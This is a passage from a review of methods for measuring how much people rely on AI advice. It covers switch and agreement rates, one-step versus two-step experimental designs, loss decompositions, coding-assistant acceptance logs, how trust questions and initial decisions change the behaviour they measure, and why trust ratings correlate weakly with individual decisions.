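Researchers can also choose cases that make disagreement more likely. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified. This gave them many more cases of wrong advice, but each participant saw an advisor that was right only half the time, so the results may not apply to one that is usually right.

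### Reliance without an initial decision

A one-step record contains no initial decision, so a researcher would know only user A's agreement rate of 85%. A's switch rate could be anywhere from 0%, if A would have matched the advice in 85% of cases anyway, to 85%, if A would never have matched it. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but would not narrow this range.

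Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study one-step decisions, in which people don't first decide without the AI, because this is closer to how people use AI at work. They define reliance as adhering to or overriding the AI's recommendation, so they don't need to know what each person would have decided alone. Asking for an initial decision can also change the result. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people who had to try first outperformed those who had AI help from the start.

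One-step records show how adherence affects accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in seven of ten two-option cases and the user adheres to seven of its recommendations. If those are the seven correct ones, she gets all ten cases right. If she adheres to all three wrong recommendations and only four correct ones, she gets four right. The adherence rate is 70% either way. The record cannot show how many of those seven answers she would have chosen without the AI.

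The estimates of unaided answers by Tejeda and colleagues fill this gap. The principle follows from the equation that connects the three rates. Solved for the switch rate, it becomes:

switch rate = (agreement rate − match rate) / (1 − match rate)

If a researcher knew from other evidence that A would match the advice in 60% of cases, the one-step record would give (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 62.5%, the same figure as the two-step record.

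Their model makes this calculation for each person and image. It first estimates θ, the probability that a person would label an image correctly without help:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s·a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d is the image's difficulty, and s describes how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. If α is the probability of switching after a disagreement, a person ends up with the AI's answer, when that answer is correct, with probability:

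θ + (1 − θ)·α

The first term covers people who would have been right anyway, and the second covers those who would have been wrong but switched. When the AI is wrong, the model replaces θ with the probability that the person would have made the same mistake alone, which it sets at (1 − θ) / (L − 1) for L possible labels.

The experiment had 16 labels, so people would rarely agree with a wrong answer by accident. Someone who is right 60% of the time would choose any particular wrong label in fewer than 3% of cases on average, so agreement with wrong advice is strong evidence of switching. With only two options, the same person would match the AI's mistakes 40% of the time. In the ChatGPT experiment, the main sign of harmful reliance is acceptance of incorrect advice, but people can match wrong advice without relying on it, as user B did.

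The model rests on several assumptions:

- People keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, and otherwise either keep it or take the AI's. They never move to a third answer.
- Ability and difficulty are the same with and without help.
- Wrong answers fall evenly across the remaining labels. In reality, someone looking at a blurred cat is more likely to guess "dog" than "airplane". If the AI makes the same mistake, the model will count some shared errors as switches.
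- The tendency to switch depends on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy, but does not change during the session. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, so their tendency may well have changed.

The assumption of equal ability can hold even for someone who forms no opinion of her own when help is available, like the doctor who never opens the X-ray. In that case, α still describes the effect of the advice, though not a change of mind.

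The model reproduced the main patterns in held-out decisions but somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved accuracy. In both the one-step estimates and the two-step experiment, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. Some of the exact switch rates differed, and different people took part in the two experiments. The evidence therefore supports using the method to compare conditions more than to estimate one person's switch rate.

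This method also needs data that ordinary one-step studies don't collect. Participants got no help in a quarter of the trials, and typically 15 people judged each image unaided. The accuracy of these estimates matters most when users would usually agree with the AI without help. Estimating A's match rate at 65% instead of 60% lowers the inferred switch rate only from 62.5% to 57%, but estimating B's at 85% instead of 90% raises it from 0% to 33%.

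Researchers can also have the same people judge the same cases twice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants classified a set of images without advice in one session and with advice in another. This gives each person's unaided answer to each image, but people may answer differently the second time even without advice. A comparison group that gets no advice in either session would show how many answers change for this reason.

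Later models are designed to infer more from limited data. *Mix and Match* treats users as a mixture of types, each with its own way of using advice, and infers the types from decisions made with AI help. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models how different forms of assistance change people's decisions. Accurate predictions of aided decisions do not alone show that a model is right about unaided ones, so these models also need to be checked against the initial decisions users make before seeing the advice.

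### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

A user can lose accuracy by following the AI too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. Counting accepted errors does not separate these problems. Guo and colleagues point out that a person working with an AI often does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have followed it more. Yet researchers who count mistakes case by case often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that the person followed it too much.

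Guo and colleagues resolve this with four scores, each an average payoff such as accuracy:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies: always keeping the initial decision and always following the AI.
- The benchmark, R, is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available information.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if she had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real user.
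- The observed score, B, is what the real user achieved.

The most that a user can gain by choosing between the answers is Δ = R − R₀. The framework expresses both losses as shares of this gain:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

The two invented users have opposite problems.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| Benchmark | 90% | 80% |
| Constrained benchmark | 90% | 75% |
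| Observed accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 100% |
| Discrimination loss | 67% | 0% |

A switched in five of the eight disagreements, the same number as an ideal decision-maker in A's position, but accepted one wrong answer and rejected one correct answer. Telling A to trust the AI more or less would not help, because A needs to recognise when the AI is wrong. B should have switched once and never did, so 100% of B's loss comes from relying too little. That loss is only one case out of 20, because B had little to gain from the AI.

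These benchmarks assume that the ideal decision-maker always knows which answer is right. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of benchmark as an upper bound, since real cases don't contain that much information. Some of A's apparent loss may therefore be unavoidable. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and test those choices on data they had set aside.

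Guo and colleagues applied the framework to earlier experiments, including one in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on the AI. Guo's team found that participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so helping users spot the AI's mistakes would improve performance more than lowering their general trust.

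They also reanalysed Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could gain little by considering the participants' judgments as well as the AI's. Such an experiment is poorly suited to showing that people and AI do better together, however well people use the advice.

The framework needs an initial decision or a good estimate of one. It covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not apply when a user settles on a number between her own and the AI's. Discrimination loss also combines two errors, since a user can misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or her own. The two losses are hard to treat separately in practice, because a change that reduces one will probably affect the other.

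### Logs from tools in everyday use

Companies collect far more data than experimenters do. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 records from an industrial coding assistant, each showing whether a programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion. This many records give a very precise acceptance rate. However, they don't show what the programmer had decided before seeing the suggestion, and a click on "accept" is a less clear sign of reliance than a final answer in an experiment.

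Users may edit or delete what they accept. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, followed accepted text and code to the end of each task. In the programming data, participants accepted 589 of 5,204 automatic completions, or about 11%. Of the accepted completions that the researchers traced, 13.7% survived intact and programmers discarded 62.2%. Of the code that programmers copied from a chatbot, none survived in full and they discarded 81.1%. If the 13.7% rate held for every accepted completion, fewer than 2% of the completions shown would have reached the final program unchanged.

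Writers behaved very differently from programmers. In 1,447 sessions of writing stories and essays with an AI, 92.8% of the characters the AI inserted remained at the end. An acceptance therefore means something different in writing than in programming. Davalos and Zhang suggest that programmers have to engage with code because they can run it and see it fail. They also warn that the two datasets differ in their users, suggestion length and how survival was measured.

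Both datasets come from short tasks set by researchers. For everyday programming, Davalos and Zhang cite a field study by Liang and colleagues (2026), in which developers removed AI completions in 31% of 53,600 recorded sequences of work. This figure can't be compared directly with the laboratory figure, which is based on pieces of code rather than sequences. But both are large enough to make a raw acceptance count a poor measure of how much AI code people use.

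Whether a completion stays in the code is also an imperfect measure of reliance. A programmer may keep a completion because it finished a line she was about to type, which saved her time without changing the result. She may also delete a suggestion after it has shown her how to solve the problem.

Users may also accept advice before reading it. The writers in the study paused for a median of 2.8 seconds just after accepting a suggestion, about nineteen times their usual gap between keystrokes. Some may have been judging the text only after accepting it, in which case the acceptance in the log is not the result of their evaluation. Checking whether the text stayed in the document does not show whether anyone read it, because unread text can stay there too.

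Timing can help identify extreme reliance. Davalos and Zhang trained a classifier that almost perfectly identified sessions in which someone pasted in nearly all of the work and lightly edited it, but they had to simulate those sessions because no public dataset contained any. Ordinary work with an AI was hard to distinguish from work with little or no AI help.

Defaults and bulk approval can inflate acceptance rates much further. Suppose a programmer reviews ten changes proposed by a coding agent one at a time, rejects four, and then approves the next forty with one click. The log shows 46 acceptances out of 50, or 92%, but she accepted only 60% of the changes she reviewed individually. The forty acceptances are also a single decision, so counting them separately makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. A form prefilled with the AI's answer causes a similar problem, because doing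 nothing counts as accepting it.

Users can rely on a suggestion even when they reject it. A programmer may dismiss a suggestion and then write her own version of it, much as the physicians in the sepsis study chose treatments adjacent to the recommended one. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) calculates an adoption rate for changes that AI agents suggest when they review code. A developer who fixes the problem in her own way could count as not adopting the suggestion. To find out why suggestions failed, the researchers also read 383 unadopted ones that had received replies. Such a sample can reveal borrowed ideas, but it leaves out every suggestion that developers ignored without comment.

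Because some of these errors overstate reliance and others understate it, no single correction to the acceptance rate will fix them. A more useful log would record whether the user opened the suggestion, how long it was on screen, whether one click approved several items, and how much of the text remained after a fixed time. It would also record what the user wrote after rejecting a suggestion, so that the two could be compared. The tool could withhold its advice in a random share of cases to estimate what users would have done alone, as Tejeda and colleagues did in their blocks without help.

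## How each method changes the behaviour it measures

Even accurate user reports and decision records can describe behaviour that wouldn't have occurred outside the experiment. Psychologists use the term "reactivity" for a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. Asking users about trust or reliance might cause reactivity, and so might asking for the initial decision needed to calculate the switch rate.

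### Why a question might change later decisions

Asking users about their reliance after a decision can affect only later decisions or, as *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* points out, decisions that they make while expecting the question. Suppose a doctor has to say after each patient how much the AI influenced her diagnosis. Answering might make her notice how rarely she opens the X-ray, so that she starts to check it. Reporting that she makes up her own mind might also commit her to that view, so that she hesitates to defer to the AI on the next patient. Or the question might leave her less time, so that she accepts more proposals unchecked. The first two effects would lower her reliance and the third would raise it, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

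Psychologists have studied the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour changes how likely they are to do it, mostly in areas such as health and shopping. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found a small average increase in the behaviour of 0.24 standard deviations. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an increase of only 0.06. The six trials with preregistered protocols showed no sign of an effect, with an average of −0.02. Miles and colleagues also found evidence of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller than the published averages.

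These results are only a rough guide to AI advice. Many of the trials asked people once about something they were likely to consider good, such as a vaccination or a health check, and Wood and colleagues found larger effects for more desirable behaviours. Users may disagree about whether following an AI is desirable. Wood and colleagues also found little support for several common explanations of the effect, including cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's stated views. Dissonance is the usual reason for expecting people to act in line with their answers.

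Experiments on confidence ratings are a closer comparison, because participants answer a question after every decision. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression*, had 97 healthy people judge which of two colours covered more of a rectangle. In some blocks they rated their confidence after each judgement. In others they pressed a number key that the computer had marked, so both conditions involved a similar interruption. Rating their confidence made people slower but more accurate, and a model of their response times suggested that they gathered more evidence before answering. If a question about AI advice had the same effect, users would make better initial decisions, which could change how often they disagree with the AI as well as how often they switch.

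Asking a question can also affect people differently without changing the average. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, gave 102 people reasoning puzzles with a question after each one. Average scores were similar across the questions. But people who had predicted high scores tended to do better when the question contained the word "confident", even if it asked how confident they were that two coloured squares matched. In a second experiment, people who had predicted low scores did worse when they rated their confidence in their answers. The groups were small and the statistical evidence was weak. Still, a question about AI advice could similarly make confident users rely on the AI less and unsure users rely on it more, without changing average reliance.

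### Tests of questions about trust

Two studies have tested directly whether asking about trust changes reliance, and neither found a difference. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) had 149 people judge patterns in images with an AI's help. Participants answered a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of cases. Neither the questionnaire's timing nor its length affected how often they agreed with the AI or how long they took. Only the first block compares people who had answered the questionnaire with people who had not, because everyone had answered it by the second.

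A result like this could mean that the question has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. For two groups of n people, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

2.8 × σ × √(2 / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rate across people. With about 75 people in each group, Schrills and colleagues could have detected a difference of roughly 0.46 standard deviations. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If the spread was the same in Schrills and colleagues' study, the smallest detectable difference in agreement would be nearly six points. If users' initial decisions matched the advice 60% of the time, that would correspond to a change of about 14 points in the switch rate.

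The design may also have made an effect less likely. Schrills and colleagues told participants how reliable the AI was, and participants agreed with it more often when the stated reliability was higher. One questionnaire may have little influence on people who already have such clear information.

In an appendix, Srinivasan and Thomason compare users who reported their trust after each science question with users who did not. All the rates in the table cover only cases in which the user's initial decision differed from the AI's.

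| Measure | Reported trust | Did not report trust |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Over-reliance | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Under-reliance | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Final accuracy | 61.9% | 60.2% |

The appendix doesn't specify group sizes or whether users were randomly assigned to report their trust. The main experiments on this task had 30 users per condition. If this comparison did too, and switch rates varied as much as in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues (a standard deviation of 26.3 points), the smallest detectable difference would be about 19 points. It may be a little lower, because each user had twice as many cases, which makes their switch rate less noisy. On the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of reporting trust runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 12. The over-reliance figures are based on even fewer cases, about six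 per user.

The study's interface had users rate their confidence in both their initial and final decisions. The comparison group, which didn't report trust, may also have given these ratings. If so, the test shows only the effect of also asking about trust.

Both studies asked about trust in the system. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some users to report, after every decision, how far they relied on the advice, and compared them with users who were not asked. The results for trust may not carry over, because a question about reliance draws attention to the user's own behaviour. If the possible answers include "I had already reached the AI's answer", a user who expects the question may start forming an opinion before she looks at the advice. She would then be deciding in two steps, even in an experiment with a one-step design.

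### How an initial decision changes reliance

Asking users for an initial decision before showing them advice can change their behaviour, even if researchers ask nothing about trust or reliance. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, gives two reasons to expect this two-step procedure to reduce reliance. People tend to anchor on what they learn or conclude first, so advice should influence them less after they have made their own assessment. Reopening a finished analysis also takes effort. Participants in the study did rely less on wrong advice when they decided first. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect of order in an experiment on product ratings, where people who had already read the customer reviews often didn't revise their ratings after seeing an AI summary.

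Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, also found less over-reliance when they made people think before following an AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other groups either made an initial decision before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. These three groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than the participants who saw them immediately.

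Spillner and colleagues found the opposite, that people who made their own prediction first were more likely to accept wrong advice. They asked participants to imagine working in a student support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of them. Of the 298 people who finished, 146 made an initial prediction before seeing the AI's, and 152 saw the AI's prediction from the start. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high in the group that predicted first. If people accepted wrong advice in 40% of the cases where the AI gave it, that increase in the odds would raise the rate to about 51%.

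Several differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict:

- **Comparison.** Buçinca and colleagues' main result combines three designs, as Kokje and colleagues point out in discussing the version with the button. The reduction could therefore have come mainly from the delay or the button. Both of their comparison groups saw explanations, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because Spillner and colleagues found more over-reliance in the two-step group with and without explanations.
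- **Task.** The meal task offered about ten options for each of two choices, while the student task had only two possible answers. With two options, an AI that disagrees with an unsure user points her straight to the only alternative. Neither experiment tested whether this matters.
- **Incentives.** Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3 regardless of accuracy, and the students' futures were not really at stake. But they argue that indifferent participants would have kept their first answer in the two-step procedure, which would have lowered over-reliance. They suggest instead that people who had already spent time on a choice were more open to the AI's suggestion.

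The face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues casts further doubt on the incentive explanation. Participants completed a one-step block and a two-step block, in which the AI's prediction appeared only if it contradicted them. They agreed more with wrong predictions in the two-step block, even though Kokje and colleagues had promised a bonus to the best 10% of participants.

Participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions in 2.12% of all decisions in the one-step block and 2.82% in the two-step block. The AI was wrong in 7.5% of cases, so they agreed with about 28% of its wrong predictions in the one-step block and 38% in the two-step block. The two-step figure is the sum of the 0.9% of decisions in which participants accepted wrong advice and the 1.92% in which they made the same mistake as the AI on their own and never saw its prediction. Counting only the 0.9% would make the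 two-step procedure seem to reduce over-reliance, but that would be an unfair comparison because the one-step figure also includes mistakes that people would have made anyway.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much the procedure changed people's readiness to switch. Kokje and colleagues' percentages imply an agreement rate of 89.0% in the one-step block. If participants would have matched 84.6% of the AI's predictions without help, as they did in the two-step block, their one-step switch rate was:

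(0.890 − 0.846) / (1 − 0.846) ≈ 29%

In the two-step block, participants switched in 44% of disagreements. The 29% figure is uncertain, because a small error in either rate would change it considerably. Participants also saw the advice only when they disagreed with it, which may have made them take it more seriously than they would in an ordinary two-step procedure. Even so, asking for an initial decision can apparently change the rate it is meant to measure.

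Asking users for an initial decision can also affect how much they say they trust the AI. Buçinca and colleagues found that people trusted the AI less in the designs that reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues found no overall effect of the procedure on trust, but it changed the apparent effect of explanations. On a five-point scale, average trust in the two-step groups was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the one-step groups, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Researchers who used only one procedure could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who used only the other. Measuring every group the same way doesn't guarantee that measurement effects cancel out, a concern Miles and colleagues also raise about health trials.

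### Control groups for measurement effects

A researcher can estimate these effects by leaving out the question, the initial decision or both for randomly chosen groups of participants. The outcome to compare depends on what the researcher recorded for each group.

| Effect to estimate | Groups to compare | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Question, in a two-step procedure | Asked and not asked after each decision | Switch rate over initial disagreements, separately for correct and wrong advice |
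| Question, in a one-step procedure | Asked and not asked after each decision | Agreement rate over all cases, separately for correct and wrong advice |
| Initial decision | Two-step and one-step, with the same questions or none | Agreement rate over all cases, separately for correct and wrong advice |

Final accuracy is a useful second outcome in all three comparisons. In the two-step test of a question, researchers should also compare match rates, in case the question makes people think harder before they see the advice.

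A one-step record gives no switch rate, but random assignment makes the agreement rates of the two groups comparable. On average, both groups would match the advice equally often without help, so a difference in their agreement rates shows that the advice influenced them differently. Dividing that difference by the share of initial disagreements converts it into a difference in switch rates:

difference in switch rate = difference in agreement rate / (1 − match rate)

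To find out why a question has an effect, the researcher needs a third group that answers an irrelevant question of about the same length, like Double and Birney's question about coloured squares. If this group behaves like the group asked about reliance, the interruption is the likely cause. If it behaves like the group asked nothing, the content of the question probably matters.

Comparing a group that is asked questions with a separate group that isn't is safer than alternating blocks with and without questions, because earlier questions can affect later blocks. As a check, if the instructions don't mention the questions, the two groups should behave alike on the first case, and any difference should appear only on later cases.

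These comparisons need more people than the existing tests had. Given the spread in switch rates that Spillner and colleagues found, detecting a change of ten percentage points takes about 110 people per group, and detecting five points takes about 435. Researchers should report a confidence interval for the difference, so that readers can see how large an effect the experiment cannot rule out.

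## How closely reports and behaviour agree

Studies usually find a weak positive relationship between what people report and what they do. The results are hard to compare because the studies asked different kinds of questions, which can lead to different errors. Some asked about trust in the system, some asked people to predict or recall their own use of AI, and a few asked how much the advice had influenced a decision.

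### Trust ratings and behaviour

The clearest figures on trust come from the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after all 15 cases, and the researchers correlated their scores with how often they had followed the AI. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one measure doesn't help predict the other.

| Measures compared | People | r | 95% confidence interval |
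|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and agreement rate (all cases) | 298 | .25 | .14 to .35 |
| Trust and switch rate (initial disagreements) | 146 | .25 | .09 to .39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 146 | .70 | .60 to .77 |

Trust scores and switch rates are related, but a correlation of .25 is not much use for predicting what one person will do. The average switch rate was 34.7%. Based on the correlation, someone whose trust score was one standard deviation above average would be expected to switch in about 41% of disagreements, and someone one standard deviation below average in about 28%. Among people with the same trust score, switch rates would still have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

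Spillner and colleagues point out that two measures of the same thing should correlate above .70, or at least above .50, and conclude that trust and reliance are distinct. The two behavioural measures do reach .70, but partly because both rates go up whenever a participant changes to the AI's answer.

Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported trusting the AI less than other participants did, but they relied on it just as much.

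Schrills and colleagues also found "notably low" correlations between trust and agreement with the AI in their pattern-judging task. Participants' behaviour followed the AI's stated reliability instead, so the researchers doubt that trust is a good general predictor of whether people depend on an AI.

### The assistant that was always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the most striking gap between a rating and behaviour in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a set of four experiments on conversations with AI advisors. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never,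 depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, so following its advice meant changing answers.

Students learned the right answer after each conversation. At the end, they rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to follow the advisor in a real situation, and how often it had been wrong. A second experiment with 128 students was the same except that nobody learned the right answers.

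| Chatbot's first four answers | Would follow it (1–7) | How often wrong (1–7) | Followed it in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Students learned the right answers* | | | |
| All right | 4.1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Half right | 3.9 | 4.6 | 80% |
| All wrong | 2.5 | 5.6 | 61% |
| *Students did not learn the right answers* | | | |
| All right | 4.5 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Half right | 3.9 | 4.0 | 88% |
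| All wrong | 3.9 | 4.0 | 89% |

Students who had watched the chatbot fail four times in a row rated it 2.5, but 61% of them still took its answer. Jones and colleagues interpret this as people noticing that an advisor is bad without acting on it.

The gap is smaller than it first appears. In the first experiment, ratings and behaviour put the three chatbots in the same order. They seem to conflict only if a rating of 2.5 should go with a low rate of following, and there is no set way to convert a point on a seven-point scale into a percentage. The fifth question was also one that each student had been very unsure about, with confidence averaging 21%. Jones and colleagues calculate that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance, so the chatbot's arguments added about 21 percentage points. The students earned nothing for accuracy, whereas the rating was about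 a real situation. They also gave the rating after learning how the fifth question had turned out, so it can't be taken as their opinion when they decided.

A third experiment shows that students relied on the chatbot much less when they were confident in their own answer. The final question was one that students had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Among those who had learned that the chatbot was wrong four times, 21% followed it, about a third of the earlier rate, although the chatbot's record was just as bad.

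In the second experiment, students who never learned the right answers still rated the always-right chatbot as having made fewer mistakes than the other two, but in their final decisions they followed all three about equally often. Answers to the question about following a chatbot's advice showed a similar pattern to the mistake ratings, although the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

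Whether reports and behaviour agree also depends on what participants are asked. In the fourth experiment, where some advisors were human, participants noticed that human advisors who had been right half the time made more errors than those who had always been right. But they did not follow the less accurate advisors significantly less, or say they would be less likely to. Their behaviour therefore matched their answers about following advice but not their answers about errors.

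### Predicted and remembered use

Other studies compare how much people say they use AI with how much they actually use it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people four short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, and let them choose whether to use a chatbot for each. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI.

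People in the second group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while those who did the tasks used it for 47%. The gap was wider for the easier tasks, where the figures were 20% and 38%. For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of answers favoured AI, but 21% to 54% of the people who did these tasks used it.

Yu and colleagues describe this as people underestimating their own use. The evidence is indirect, because the predictions and the behaviour came from different people. The researchers used separate groups so that stating a preference would not push anyone to act consistently with it. The question was also about preference, and someone can prefer to do sums unaided but still use a chatbot that is open in front of them.

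Part of the gap may come from habits that form during the session. In another of the team's experiments, people assigned to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it. Someone reading a list of tasks has no reason to account for such habits.

People seem to recall how they have used AI no more accurately than they predict how they will use it. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, about 140,000 messages in total. Before uploading them, participants ranked eight ways of using AI for personal questions, such as having it make a decision or having it set out the options. A language model then sorted the messages into the same eight categories. Only 12 of the 52 participants had correctly named their most frequent use. If everyone had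 picked one of the eight at random, six or seven would have been right.

Participants also made consistent mistakes, overestimating how often they asked for help with their own thinking and underestimating how often they asked the AI for a judgement, a decision or a finished message. When requests for a judgement, decision or finished message were in a person's actual top three uses, 49% were in the bottom three of that person's own list or missing from it. For requests for help with thinking, the figure was 19%. One participant wrote after seeing the results, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

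Some of the disagreement may arise because participants understood the categories differently from the model, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Even the two trained researchers who checked the model's labels agreed with it on only 72% and 74% of messages. Nearly all participants accepted the results as accurate after seeing them, but people may also defer to a detailed report about themselves. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the last six months of messages, so it is not explained by people forgetting what they did years ago.

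Yu and colleagues asked for a forecast, and Cheng and colleagues asked for a summary of months of use, so neither study tested reports about a decision just made. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis from an AI doesn't have to forecast anything and only has to remember the last minute. But she does have to judge whether the advice changed her answer, which neither study covered. People can open a chatbot without following its advice, and the donated histories contain what people asked for but not what they did with the replies. The two studies are a reason to be suspicious of general questions such as "How much do you rely on AI?", but they are much weaker evidence against asking about a decision a person has just made.

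### Reported and measured influence

The most important test of post-decision reports compares the influence people report straight after a decision with the influence the advice actually had. Few studies come close to making this comparison. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues could show at most whether people who report more influence also agree with the AI more often, not whether they know which decisions the AI changed. Even that link would be less clear because participants who already agreed with the AI could truthfully report no influence.

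A question about reliance plausibly tracks reliance better than a question about trust does, but the one moderate correlation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is only weak evidence of this.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, has a design better suited to comparing reports with behaviour. Participants rank a set of options, receive advice based on a ranking assigned to the AI, and rank the options again. The researchers separately measure what each participant thought of the AI, whether they recognised its influence, and how far their rankings moved. They can therefore distinguish someone who dislikes the AI and knows that it swayed her from someone who was swayed without noticing.

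The product-rating experiment by Wang and colleagues also measured movement directly, but participants were asked about helpfulness, so it too does not show how well people answer a direct question about influence.

### Why averages correlate so strongly

One set of results seems to contradict all the weak correlations. Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of .80 to .95 between users' trust ratings and their switch rates on the next problem. Trust also correlated with over-reliance (.50 to .78) and under-reliance (−.90 to −.74), both counted over cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI.

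These figures describe pooled decisions, not individual decisions or individual people. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions that followed each rating from 0 to 10 and calculated one switch rate per rating. They then correlated the ratings with these switch rates, giving more weight to ratings with more decisions behind them. The correlation therefore uses at most 11 points, however many decisions were pooled.

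Suppose users make 200 decisions in which they initially disagree with the AI, 40 at each of five levels of trust.

| Trust rating before the decision | Decisions | Switches to the AI's answer | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 3 | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 5 | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 7 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 9 | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The correlation between the five ratings and the five switch rates is .93. Correlating the ratings with the 200 individual decisions from the same data, scored 1 for a switch and 0 for no switch, gives .24. The first calculation does not account for differences between decisions at the same level of trust. At the highest level, 14 of the 40 decisions went against the AI, and at the lowest level, 12 of the 40 went with it.

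The two figures are linked by a simple formula, where SD is the standard deviation:

r over decisions = r over averages × (SD of the averages / SD of the decisions)

In the example, the standard deviation is 12.9 percentage points for the five averages and 49.9 points for single decisions, which can only be 0% or 100%. So the correlation over decisions is .93 × 12.9 / 49.9 = .24. It could approach .93, the correlation over averages, only if users with low trust almost never switched and users with high trust almost always did.

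Srinivasan and Thomason's results for doctors suggest a similar difference. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when trust was low and 40% at other times. That is a large effect for anyone designing a medical tool. But if we treat trust as either low or not low, these rates give a correlation over single decisions of at most about .28, however many decisions fell into each group. This is close to what Spillner and colleagues found, although the two figures measure different things.

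Spillner and colleagues also used averages, but they averaged each person's decisions separately into a switch rate, so the differences between people with the same level of trust stayed in the data. Srinivasan and Thomason merged everyone who gave the same rating, which removes those differences as well.

Both calculations are correct. The strong correlation shows that switching becomes more common as trust rises, which is enough to tell when users in general are at risk of accepting bad advice. The weak one shows that a rating poorly predicts what a particular user will do next. Pooling also mixes in differences between people. If each row of the invented table were a single user who gave the same rating throughout, the correlation would still be .93.

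### How measurement error lowers a correlation

Weak correlations can also come from noisy measures. The more a kitchen scale's readings vary for the same object, the more weakly they correlate with anything, including true weight. Psychologists describe this noise with a measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Reliability ranges from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

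If the errors in two measures are unrelated, noise lowers the correlation between them in a predictable way:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of .9 and the switch rate has a reliability of .5, an observed correlation of .25 implies a true correlation of about .37. This is .25 divided by the square root of .9 × .5, which is about .67.

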